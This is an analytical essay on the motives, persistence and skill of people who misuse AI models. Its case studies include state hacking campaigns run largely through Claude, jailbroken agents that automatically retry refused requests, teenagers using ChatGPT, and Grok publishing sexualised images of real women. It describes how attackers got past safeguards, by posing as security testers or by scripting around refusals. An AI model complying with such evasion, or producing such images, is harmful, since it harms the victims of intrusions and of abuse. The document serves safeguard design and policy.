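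Anthropic gave its findings on some of the cases to governments and other AI companies, which may be able to test them privately. An independent panel of biologists could also read the conversations in confidence and publish its opinion. Until somebody does this, the cases are good evidence that state-linked scientists want American models and will evade restrictions to get them, but much weaker evidence that any of those scientists wanted a weapon.

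### Working for a state or a cause

State operators have patience, colleagues and a budget, and their job often involves harming other people. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign, which it called GTG-1002, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators posed as security testers and used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

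Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could use to check its account. The September 2026 report includes such evidence for several hacking operations, but not for the biological cases. By then, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every kind of hacker it investigated.

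Spies mostly want information, so harm is a means to an end for them or for the government that receives the information. The harm can still be very serious. One group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole emails from makers of drone components during a war in which drones kill people every day. Basu describes a China-linked operator who looked for Uyghurs in Syria to pay or pressure into informing on armed Uyghur groups, partly by exploiting their separation from relatives in Xinjiang.

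People who build weapons are closer to wanting harm, since weapons are meant to be able to hurt people. A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. After a test rocket apparently failed, the team asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team produced a working weapon. Its members might well call their work national defence, and so might engineers at an American arms company. Calling the intent harmful does not settle whether a particular war is just.

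State operators also adapt when a model refuses. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic produced radio propaganda with Claude and asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected particular people, even though the propaganda continued. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, who still built surveillance software by other means. Counting refusals would therefore overstate what the safeguards achieved.

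In the spring of 2026, a French speaker attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic calls this person a hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause. The hacktivist apparently worked alone and used stolen keys to run Claude at other people's expense. They tracked 42 targets, got inside at least 14, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform.

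The hacktivist then combined stolen data from many sources into a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. The hacktivist may have wanted to weaken the movement or to punish its supporters, but either way must have expected some of them to face threats, lost jobs or worse. The data also included the records of students, some of them children, who were almost certainly not the intended targets.

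Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn a minor activist into a serious threat, and one person did produce what looks like the work of a team. But the hacktivist may already have been an excellent programmer. They used Claude to find and exploit a previously undocumented flaw and wrote several tools of their own, so the case is clearer evidence of what a skilled and angry person can do with a model than of what a beginner can.

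### Whether an employee shares the employer's motive

A government and the people who work for it can share a goal without sharing a motive. An intelligence agency wants a rival's files because they might be useful in a negotiation or a war. The employee who steals them may want a salary or a promotion, feel patriotic, or fear the consequences of refusing. The agency will keep stealing files until it no longer needs them, but the employee will stop when the contract ends or a better job comes along.

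In two of the cases that Anthropic describes, the operator's circumstances were ordinary. One operator was a Chinese student who was interviewing at a security company, and spying may have been partly a way to start a career. The student's group studied foreign governments' networks but broke most directly into organisations in China, which patriotism does not explain very well.

A small team in Russia tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets without a person's approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team's members claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and other sources, but Anthropic could not confirm this. They might have taken on the drone project as another job, out of conviction, or both.

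Someone who is paid to design such a drone still knows what it is for. Like the seller of unrestricted chatbots, that person has accepted harm to others in exchange for an income. Most of the Biopreparat researchers had neither the motive nor the intent, because they didn't know what their work was for. Other employees fall between these cases because they suspect the truth but prefer not to ask, and a provider is unlikely to identify them from a chat log.

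Aum's members also took orders, but from a leader they believed in, Asahara. Danzig and colleagues describe how the leadership persuaded, isolated or killed members who disagreed with its violence. A chemist in the group could have shared Asahara's aim, feared him, or moved from one motive to the other.

For a safeguard, the employer's persistence matters more than the employee's, because an agency can replace a bored operator the next day and pass on the notes. Public exposure may deter individuals more than institutions. A student who wants a respectable career has reason to fear being named in a report, whereas a ministry can deny everything and continue.

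### The argument from rarity

AI providers often justify strict safeguards by arguing that a tiny number of attackers account for most of the expected harm. Expected harm is the number of dangerous people, times the amount the model raises each one's chance of success, times the harm a success would do. In biology, for example, Anthropic says the evidence about what its newest models could contribute is uncertain, but it restricts them because the consequences could be catastrophic.

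Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people try to get past safeguards in a year. Ten of them want to kill on a huge scale, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. One in 100,000 of the others indirectly causes a death, perhaps through a fraud or a copied jailbreak, which comes to about ten deaths. A single successful attack would then kill about 1,000 times as many people as all the others combined.

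| How much the model raises each of the ten people's chance of success | Expected extra deaths from those ten | Expected extra deaths from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | About 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | About 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | About 10 |

The ten dominate if the model improves their chances by more than one in 10,000, but they hardly matter if the improvement is one in a million. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to show that the model gives such people a real advantage, not just that they exist.

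Sceptics reply that few people who want mass death have the skill or patience to cause it. The violence cases partly support them. Livelsberger asked questions for an hour, and Van Rootselaar only needed to know how to use another account. Neither attempted anything as difficult as a biological weapon. Aum was patient and had trained scientists, but its biological programme still failed. People with advanced training in virology have rarely wanted to start an epidemic.

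If the world has been fairly safe because few people have both the skill and the wish to cause serious harm, a capable model might weaken that protection by supplying some of the skill. Attackers may also need less patience, since somebody else may already have published a jailbreak or an uncensored model. And Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can keep trying for years once its leaders have decided to kill.

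How much skill a model can supply is still in dispute. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its newest ones. This statement doesn't establish how much the newest models help, and it comes from the company that sells them. There appear to be no publicly known biological attacks in which a chatbot played a part. This is encouraging, but biological attacks were so rare before chatbots that a few years without one prove little.

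State operators don't fit either side of this dispute very well. They have skill and patience, so the sceptics' reply doesn't apply to them. But most want information, influence or better weapons rather than an epidemic, and they can often turn to their own experts when a model refuses. Their harm is likely to come from many separate operations, some of which are already succeeding, so estimating it doesn't depend on a guess about one enormous disaster.

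The argument from rarity therefore supports strict limits on the few kinds of biological and chemical help that could contribute to thousands of deaths, even if those limits annoy many honest scientists. It applies much less to shootings, because a person can plan one with ordinary information and doesn't need a chatbot to get a weapon. For somebody like Van Rootselaar, a refusal may matter less than whether anyone who reads the flagged conversation calls the police.

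## Mixed and changing motives

A person who attacks a model may have several reasons at once. Pliny the Liberator, for example, wanted models to be free, enjoyed beating companies and did paid red teaming. Reasons can also change, as when someone starts for fun and carries on for money. People who get a copy of a jailbreak or a program may use it for reasons its maker never had. Calling someone a hobbyist or a criminal can therefore mislead a provider about what would stop the attacks. Making an attack unprofitable won't deter a person who also enjoys it, and banning the maker won't stop people who already have a copy.

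### Several motives at once

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using other people's passwords to sign up for phone lines with Rakuten Mobile. The boys had met through online games, according to NTT Security Japan's monthly report, *サイバーセキュリティレポート 2025.03* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported that they had admitted the allegations. Police believed they had obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months and sold them for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). The boys spent the money on online casinos and game consoles.

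One of the boys told investigators that he had wanted to attract attention with a sophisticated crime. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) attributes the statement to a junior high school student, while NTT Security Japan attributes it to the high school student who led the programming. Money was clearly a large part of the motive too. One fraudulent line would have been enough to show that the scheme worked, but they sold about 2,500 at an average of ¥3,000 each. In March, police arrested two of the boys again, on suspicion of using stolen card details to buy about ¥3.5 million worth of goods. The boy who wanted attention may also have been proud of these numbers.

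There is less evidence that money motivated the attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the company's app in January of that year. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted the charges and told investigators it was fun to find vulnerabilities. He allegedly obtained about 7.25 million sets of membership information, but police had not confirmed any misuse. He apparently also wanted an audience, since he announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media.

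A month before the Kaikatsu arrest, however, police had arrested the same boy for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card. His case could therefore fit under play, status and profit. Jiji Press does not say when he allegedly bought the cards, so he may have moved from puzzles to theft, started with the alleged fraud, or done both all along.

Both boys' explanations reached the public through the police, and a suspect has good reason to say he acted for fun rather than out of greed. Their actions before they were questioned are better evidence. The Kaikatsu suspect's live posts suggest that he wanted recognition, and the Rakuten group's sales suggest that its members wanted money. No similar evidence shows whether either boy enjoyed the work, although a boy who had programmed since elementary school probably did.

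### What ChatGPT contributed

Accounts of ChatGPT's part in the Rakuten case differ. NTT Security Japan's summary of press reports says the high school student used it to make the program that signed up for lines. The Japan Times says the program itself used ChatGPT, and The Star says the boys used it to work more efficiently. None mentions ChatGPT refusing a request. Software that fills in a form automatically has many innocent uses, so the boys may not have needed to get past a safeguard.

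They also depended on things that no chatbot gave them. They had bought about 3.3 billion sets of login details from someone they met on Telegram. Rakuten Mobile let existing customers add lines without showing identity documents again, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について（指導）* (2025) explains. The ministry put the number of affected lines at 7,002 or more, belonging to 4,609 people. The police's first figure for the lines was much lower. Even if the boys only wanted lines to sell, the same passwords gave access to records of whom those customers had called and texted.

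In the Kaikatsu case, police believe the boy got past ChatGPT's safeguards to have it help him write and modify his attack program. The Japanese National Police Agency's annual report on cyber threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), describes the case under a heading about crimes that misuse AI. That section opens with the concern that AI will make attack information easier to reach for people without specialist knowledge. But the boy had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, so his case is a poor example of AI enabling a novice.

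A third Japanese case shows more clearly how a skilled teenager divides the work with a model. In July 2026, police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in less than four hours. He said he had no grudge against the company, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that police said he found the flaw by studying the service's network traffic. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the code for cancelling accounts himself, found it too slow, and finished it in another programming language with ChatGPT's help. By his account, the model mostly made the attack faster, which may have mattered a good deal to the company because a slower program would have given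 its staff more time to notice.

### From play to crime

The Japanese boys resemble the young offenders in *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), a study by Britain's National Crime Agency that drew on interviews with offenders and people on the edge of offending. Many started with game cheats and modified games, then moved on to hacking forums, and some committed crimes without thinking much about the consequences. Money often mattered less to them than completing a challenge and proving themselves to people they knew online. In 2015, the average suspect in the agency's cybercrime investigations was 17 years old, compared with 37 in its drug cases.

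In *Digital drift and the criminal interaction order* (2015), the criminologists Andrew Goldsmith and Russell Brewer argued that the internet makes it easier for young people to drift in and out of crime. A teenager can find criminal contacts without joining a gang, try something illegal from a bedroom, and leave by logging off. Goldsmith and Brewer took the idea of drift from David Matza, an American sociologist who argued in the 1960s that most young delinquents are committed to neither crime nor a law-abiding life and move between the two.

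A chatbot could replace some of those contacts by answering questions that a beginner once had to ask on a forum. In the Rakuten case, however, the boys still relied on people they had met online.

People can also drift out of crime. Marcus Hutchins, a British programmer, helped create software for stealing bank details when he was young. He later became a security researcher and, in 2017, stopped the spread of WannaCry, a program that had locked computers around the world. In 2019 an American judge sentenced him for the earlier work but gave him no further time in custody. A label based on his teenage conduct would have been badly wrong a few years later.

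One test of the theory began in late 2017, when the National Crime Agency started paying for search advertisements warning that services for knocking websites offline were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. You would expect this if many customers were only loosely attached to crime and a mild warning could put them off. But the researchers counted attacks, not people, so they couldn't tell who had stopped or whether those people had been playing.

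Holt, Brewer and Goldsmith (2019) argue that heavy-handed policing can leave young people feeling unjustly treated, which may weaken their reasons for obeying the law.

Nobody seems to know how many curious people go on to offend. Studies of offenders can't answer the question because they leave out curious people who did nothing illegal. Suppose that 90 out of 100 convicted hackers had started with game cheats. If a million people had used the same cheats, those 90 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Police figures have the same problem. NTT Security Japan notes that 72 of the 259 people whom Japanese police caught for unauthorised access in 2024 were teenagers. This shows that teenagers are a large share of the people caught, but not how likely a curious teenager is to be caught.

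Studies that start with a wider group suggest that serious offending is rare. In *Characterizing Eve* (2018), Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues examined a very large hacking forum and concluded that the vast majority of members were involved in minor deviance at most. These members had chosen to join a hacking forum, so serious offending is probably even rarer among ordinary curious users. But researchers can't see what members do in private. In a 2022 European survey of about 8,000 people aged 16 to 19, roughly one in ten admitted to hacking. The survey didn't follow them over time, though, and "hacking" can include guessing a friend's password.

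A better study would recruit people who had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal and survey them again several years later, whether or not they had been in trouble. Grosse and Ebert's 231 respondents would be too few, because if one in 1,000 such people went on to commit a serious computer crime, a group that size would most likely contain none. A provider with millions of accounts could study a large enough group, but it would see only what people did on its own service.

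### When somebody else uses the work

Even when a person's motives don't change, someone else may use their work for a different purpose. The Rakuten boys seem to have wanted attention and cash, but the program they wrote reached another teenager, who broke into accounts himself. The Star reports that he used the money to fund a group he belonged to, which defamed people online, among other activities.

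People also shared the Kaikatsu program in a social media group chat, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. In July 2026, police arrested an 18-year-old company employee over the same attack. The employee denied part of the allegations. Police suspected that others had taken part, including a boy then in his last year of elementary school. The police may have a record of who sent the program to whom, but nothing public explains why each person in the chat wanted it.

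Jailbreaks are harder to trace, because people who copy them rarely credit the source. Shen and colleagues named their paper after the best-known early one, Do Anything Now. Reddit users began posting and improving it in late 2022, many of them apparently for amusement. By 2024, the company Abnormal Security was listing it among jailbreaks circulating on cybercrime forums. This shows that a hobbyists' jailbreak reached criminals, but not that any of them used it to commit a crime.

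The link is better established for models, because researchers can sometimes identify which model a product uses. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 chatbots and services that offered malicious help, and identified eight models behind them. One was Pygmalion-13B, which hobbyists had built for conversations with fictional characters. Another was an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download. Most of the 212 were on public chatbot websites, so many may have been experiments rather than criminal businesses.

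Findings from security research also reach people with other motives, such as the extortionist who studied bounty reports. The clearest example predates chatbots. In 2011, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released a program called Mimikatz to demonstrate that Windows kept passwords where an intruder could get them. He had reported the weakness to Microsoft, which did not consider it serious, and he has said he wrote the program partly to learn a programming language. Security testers, criminals and spies all adopted it. In 2017, the makers of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine and cost companies billions of dollars, built a version of Mimikatz into their attack. Microsoft strengthened Windows after Delpy's release, but many organisations kept using older versions.

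### What the first person is responsible for

One view is that responsibility passes to whoever decides to do the harm. Hart and Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal link between the first person's conduct and the result. A student who posts a jailbreak as a joke has not defrauded anyone, and a fraudster who copies it could have chosen not to. If people were responsible for every use of what they publish, they could hardly publish a chemistry textbook or a report on a security flaw.

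The opposing view is that people should answer for harm they could easily foresee and prevent. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't blame everything on the child who picks it up. Hart and Honoré could agree about the gun, because a child doesn't make a free and informed choice. It is harder to say whether someone who knows that fraudsters read a forum may post a working jailbreak there and hold only the fraudsters responsible for what follows. The poster could often easily report the jailbreak first, or describe the weakness without the text that exploits it. Someone who skips these precautions to reach a bigger audience is still not a fraudster, but has put other people at risk for a small benefit.

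People who publish jailbreaks often defend themselves by saying that someone else would have released the same thing. If that is true, a single release adds less harm than it seems to. But every publisher can say this, including the first, and the same argument would excuse a getaway driver whom the robbers could have replaced. The excuse is stronger for reposting a jailbreak that is already on ten websites than for releasing a new one.

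Japanese courts decided such a case long before ChatGPT. Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally. A court in Kyoto convicted him in 2006 of assisting them, but a higher court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 2011. It reasoned that a developer becomes an accomplice only if he recognises and accepts a high probability that more than an exceptional few users will break the law. Knowing that some users may do so is not enough.

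Under that test, the program for opening Rakuten lines with other people's passwords would be an easy case, since it has hardly any lawful use. A jailbreak that people mostly use to write rude jokes is closer to Winny, or even easier to excuse. The test works less well for a method that gives dangerous help on many subjects, because it is based on the share of users who break the law and ignores how much damage each of them does. One misuse of such a method could outweigh 10,000 harmless uses.

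Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that somebody is likely to use it to commit or assist a computer offence. The supplier's motive is not part of the test, so a person who shares an attack program for fun can be as guilty as one who sells it. It is less clear whether this would cover a jailbreak. A jailbreak's text could count as data, but getting a chatbot to write something that its provider forbids is not necessarily a computer offence.

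The publisher's motive may matter more once the harm is known. Someone who wanted a flaw fixed has a reason to warn the provider and stop sharing the method, while someone who wanted attention may be pleased that it has spread. Deleting a post or a model doesn't remove existing copies, but it can still prevent some later harm. A person who learns that fraudsters are using their jailbreak and then publishes an improved version can no longer say they didn't expect it to be used for fraud.

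## Whether motive predicts persistence, skill and harm

Most people would expect a bored teenager who attacks a chatbot to be less dangerous than a professional thief. The argument for that expectation has three premises:

1. A person's motive determines how long they keep trying.
2. It determines what skill they bring or buy.
3. It determines what they do with the output.

Persistence and skill make success more likely, and how people use the output determines how much harm a success does. Motive can fail to predict any one of these even when it predicts the other two. Knowing people's motives would tell a provider whom to worry about only if motive predicted all three. For example, a curious person may try for weeks and then do nothing with the result, and someone with a cruel plan may drop it after one refusal.

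Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument. To do so, researchers would have to record people's motives in advance, log every attempt, and find out what each person did afterwards. Existing studies cover one premise at a time, and many include only people who got caught.

### How much persistence matters

Suppose every attempt to get past a safeguard has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of the next. A person who makes n attempts fails every time with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

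1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million curious people make ten attempts each and 100 determined people make 300 each. About 95,600 curious people and 95 determined people succeed, a ratio of roughly 1,000 to one. A provider that could identify the determined people would be right to consider each of them more likely to succeed. But if it found a successful jailbreak and guessed that a determined person was responsible, it would almost always be wrong.

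Better safeguards narrow this gap without closing it:

| Chance of success per attempt | Curious people who succeed, out of a million | Determined people who succeed, out of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 651,000 | 100 | About 6,500 to 1 |
| 1% | About 95,600 | 95 | About 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 26 | About 380 to 1 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 3 | About 340 to 1 |

When success is very unlikely, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of success, so each group's chance depends almost entirely on how many attempts it makes. The curious people make ten million attempts between them, about 333 times the determined people's 30,000. The ratio between the two groups' chances can't fall below about 333 unless the determined group grows, tries for longer or has better methods.

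More successes don't necessarily mean more harm. With p at 1%, the two groups would do equal harm if a determined person's success did about 1,000 times as much damage as a curious person's. That ratio is plausible if the curious people mostly get rude poems and the determined ones steal customer databases, but much less plausible if people in both groups get and post the same thing, such as a humiliating picture of a real woman. We therefore can't tell from the calculation which group matters more without specifying what counts as a success.

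Real attempts are not independent, which can help either group. People learn from their failures, which raises a persistent person's chances. In Anthropic's public contest, for example, all four people who passed every level did so in the last two days. But repeating a hopeless method achieves nothing. If one person in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do, the average first attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but nobody improves their chances by making 300 attempts instead of one. A provider may also close the account long before the 300th attempt. And once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the people who copy it may need only one or two attempts.

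The example also assumes that curious people stop early, which the first premise was meant to establish. The enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed usually stopped within an afternoon, but the 4chan players competed every day for weeks. Livelsberger, who was planning an explosion, asked his questions within an hour, while Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for years. People with the same motive vary so much in how long they continue that motive is only a rough guide to persistence.

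### Skill and the 832 banned accounts

Motive is also a rough guide to skill. The Osaka boy who told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, while some people who want to steal for a living can barely program. But even a perfect link would be of little use to a provider if unskilled people could do as much with a model as skilled ones. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 has some evidence on whether they can.

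Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Technical skill was part of the score, so the researchers removed skill from the score before comparing the two. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest. According to Anthropic, the least skilled people used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

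The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. Only 54 accounts used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, and their risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Preparatory work, such as writing malicious software, was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest. The Chinese spying campaign GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts.

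The study can't show whether motive predicts danger, because its score is partly based on a judgment of intent. In the researchers' example, a curious novice gets no points for intent, while someone with an openly malicious aim does. If thieves scored higher than hobbyists, part of the reason would be that investigators had already judged them to be thieves. When Guru and colleagues left skill out of the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order. The researchers appear to have published no similar check for intent.

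The low correlation with skill may also be misleading. An expert needs less help than a beginner, so the model may contribute little to an expert's attack even when the attack does enormous damage. A score that gives points for the model's contribution will therefore tend to understate how much an attacker's skill affects the harm to victims.

The selection of accounts probably weakens the correlation further. The data covers only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse. Unskilled people whose requests led nowhere are unlikely to be among them, so the unskilled people in the data are probably the ones who got unusually far. Careful experts whom Anthropic never noticed are missing too. Skill may have made a much bigger difference among everyone who tried to attack something with Claude than it did in this data.

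The rise from 33% to 56% has a similar problem, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. They also point out that using Claude to find valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while using it for phishing became 8.6% less common. This suggests that behaviour changed, though investigators who get better at spotting one kind of activity will also find more of it.

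### Two intruders with little skill

Two cases from 2026 show in more detail what an unskilled person can get an AI agent to do. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by itself. In June, the research group OALABS described a man who had used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered them and gave the researchers the man's entire working directory, which contained more than 1,000 sessions.

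Many of the attacker's instructions were as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name and employment profile. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

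He posed as a security researcher, and in all those sessions Claude objected on policy grounds only nine times and Codex once. Most of the objections came when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen. He eventually got some suggestions, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, mentions a failed attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

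If he wanted money, he seems to have failed to get it. This fits an observation by Hughes and colleagues that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of dull work such as administration and turning stolen goods into cash. But the companies lost their data whether or not he profited from it.

The second intruder, a French-speaking man known as BabidiGhost, did far more damage. He used a jailbroken agent to take over 1,093 servers in four weeks, according to *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) by the security company SOCRadar. SOCRadar had first described him a week before that report, after he left a server's files open to the internet.

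In the nine days the first report covered, the attacker typed 1,801 orders in ordinary language. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a translation of one, in which he asked for 13 files of bank account records, "nice and tidy". He sometimes couldn't find the files the agent had made for him, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026). The agent wrote the attack programs and went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland.

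SOCRadar examined 14 of these targets closely. The agent fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only scouted the other five. It stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from Belgian municipalities. Every break-in relied on a known kind of carelessness, such as a weak password or software that nobody had updated. A second login step stopped the agent at some targets, and one cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack programs.

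The agent supplied persistence as well as skill. It sent 5,779 requests to its model, and software handled refusals automatically, so that only 41 refusals remained. BabidiGhost therefore didn't need the patience to argue with a chatbot. When software can keep trying by itself, a person's willingness to continue after a refusal matters less, whatever the motive.

ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that the agent targeted 19,979 servers and took over 1,093 of them. It failed about 95% of the time, but the recorded bill for using the model was only about $27. The agent also took control of videoconferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya and sent 7,647 emails demanding payment of a fake Belgian tax fine. The emails are known to have captured at least seven payment cards. The operation continued after access to the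 model was lost on 14 November, and BabidiGhost was still giving orders on 25 November.

The later findings make his lack of skill less certain. SOCRadar now rates his skill as "low-to-moderate". It previously described BlackHatSect0r, the group whose tools he used, as a separate and skilled crew, but now treats the name as one of his brands. If he had experienced partners, or had learned more than his orders suggest, the case is weaker evidence that a model can replace skill. Whoever built the tools had also already done some of the hard work for him.

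Researchers could study both men only because they made beginners' mistakes. A skilled intruder would probably have left less evidence, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate a beginner whose agent broke into nothing. The cases show that an unskilled person can now break into many organisations, but they don't show how often this happens.

Most beginners seem to get much less, judging by both the Cambridge forum study and the attackers' logs collected by Talos. One French-speaking operator in the logs was better at running break-ins than at programming, and the resulting tools contained mislabelled weaknesses and features that didn't work.

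Some of the disagreement may come from timing. The last forum threads in the Cambridge study date from July 2026. That month, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that high costs, limited access and a lack of reasons to change tactics were becoming smaller obstacles for criminals. BabidiGhost's operation began in October.

Attackers may still need skill to break into a chosen target, but they may need much less if they don't care whom they rob. A beginner with an agent can try thousands of badly protected servers and use any they get into, which takes little judgment. Breaking into one particular bank is much harder. ThreatRoundup reports that BabidiGhost's agent found 49 bank addresses and couldn't reach any of them.

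Motive still has some effect on skill, because a person who expects to earn money has a reason to buy tools or hire help. But the same help costs only $27, so someone who is merely curious, or angry with a former employer, could easily afford it too.

### What people did with Grok

Motive seems most likely to matter once a person has the output. Someone who wants to make a drug buys the ingredients after getting the recipe, while someone who got it for fun does nothing more with it. This difference exists only if there is something left to do after the model answers. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok left users with little more to do to commit one kind of abuse.

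Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted to make and spread a fake sexual image used to need a suitable tool, a photograph of the victim, a private place to generate the picture, and a site to post it on. On X, a user could instead reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread, so the user no longer had to decide whether to share it.

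On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used software to examine 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

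The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a higher number by also counting images of men and children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in all. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.

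These estimates use broad definitions. The campaign group counted people in swimwear or underwear, so its total may include pictures that people made of themselves or that the subjects wouldn't have minded. Even so, the volume was very large. By comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, but the comparison is useful partly because the forum's members had to make an effort and Grok's users hardly did.

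Few of these users can have needed a jailbreak. In the formula, their chance of success per attempt was close to 100%. Persistence then makes almost no difference, because almost everyone succeeds the first time, and the amount of abuse depends on how many people choose to ask.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the users about their motives. The timing of the surge suggests that many were joining a craze that Musk had encouraged. Others presumably wanted sexual pictures or to humiliate someone. One woman replied to an altered picture of herself, "Immediately delete this", and learning that the user had meant it as a joke would hardly have helped her.

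X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell significantly. X then announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The earlier fall suggests many people would not pay even a small price to make these pictures. But the limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, so some users may have continued in private.

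Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. In 1,526 of these, or about 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. In 57 of those cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so the images may have been consensual.

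The 3% isn't directly comparable with the January estimates because Fontana and colleagues looked for explicit requests, while the earlier estimates came from classifying the pictures themselves. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the limits, so they couldn't say whether the rate had changed.

Their figures on users are more useful for testing persistence:

| Users | Number of people | Share of the 1,526 cases |
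|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 44% |
| More than one case | 170 | 56% |
| The nine most active, who are also among the 170 | 9 | 20% |

The nine most active users averaged about 34 cases each. Banning them would have prevented a fifth of the known cases, with very little effect on anyone else. But banning all 170 repeat users would still have left 44% of the cases, each from a person who appeared only once. The researchers collected only a sample of conversations, so some of those 669 people may have been much more active than they appear.

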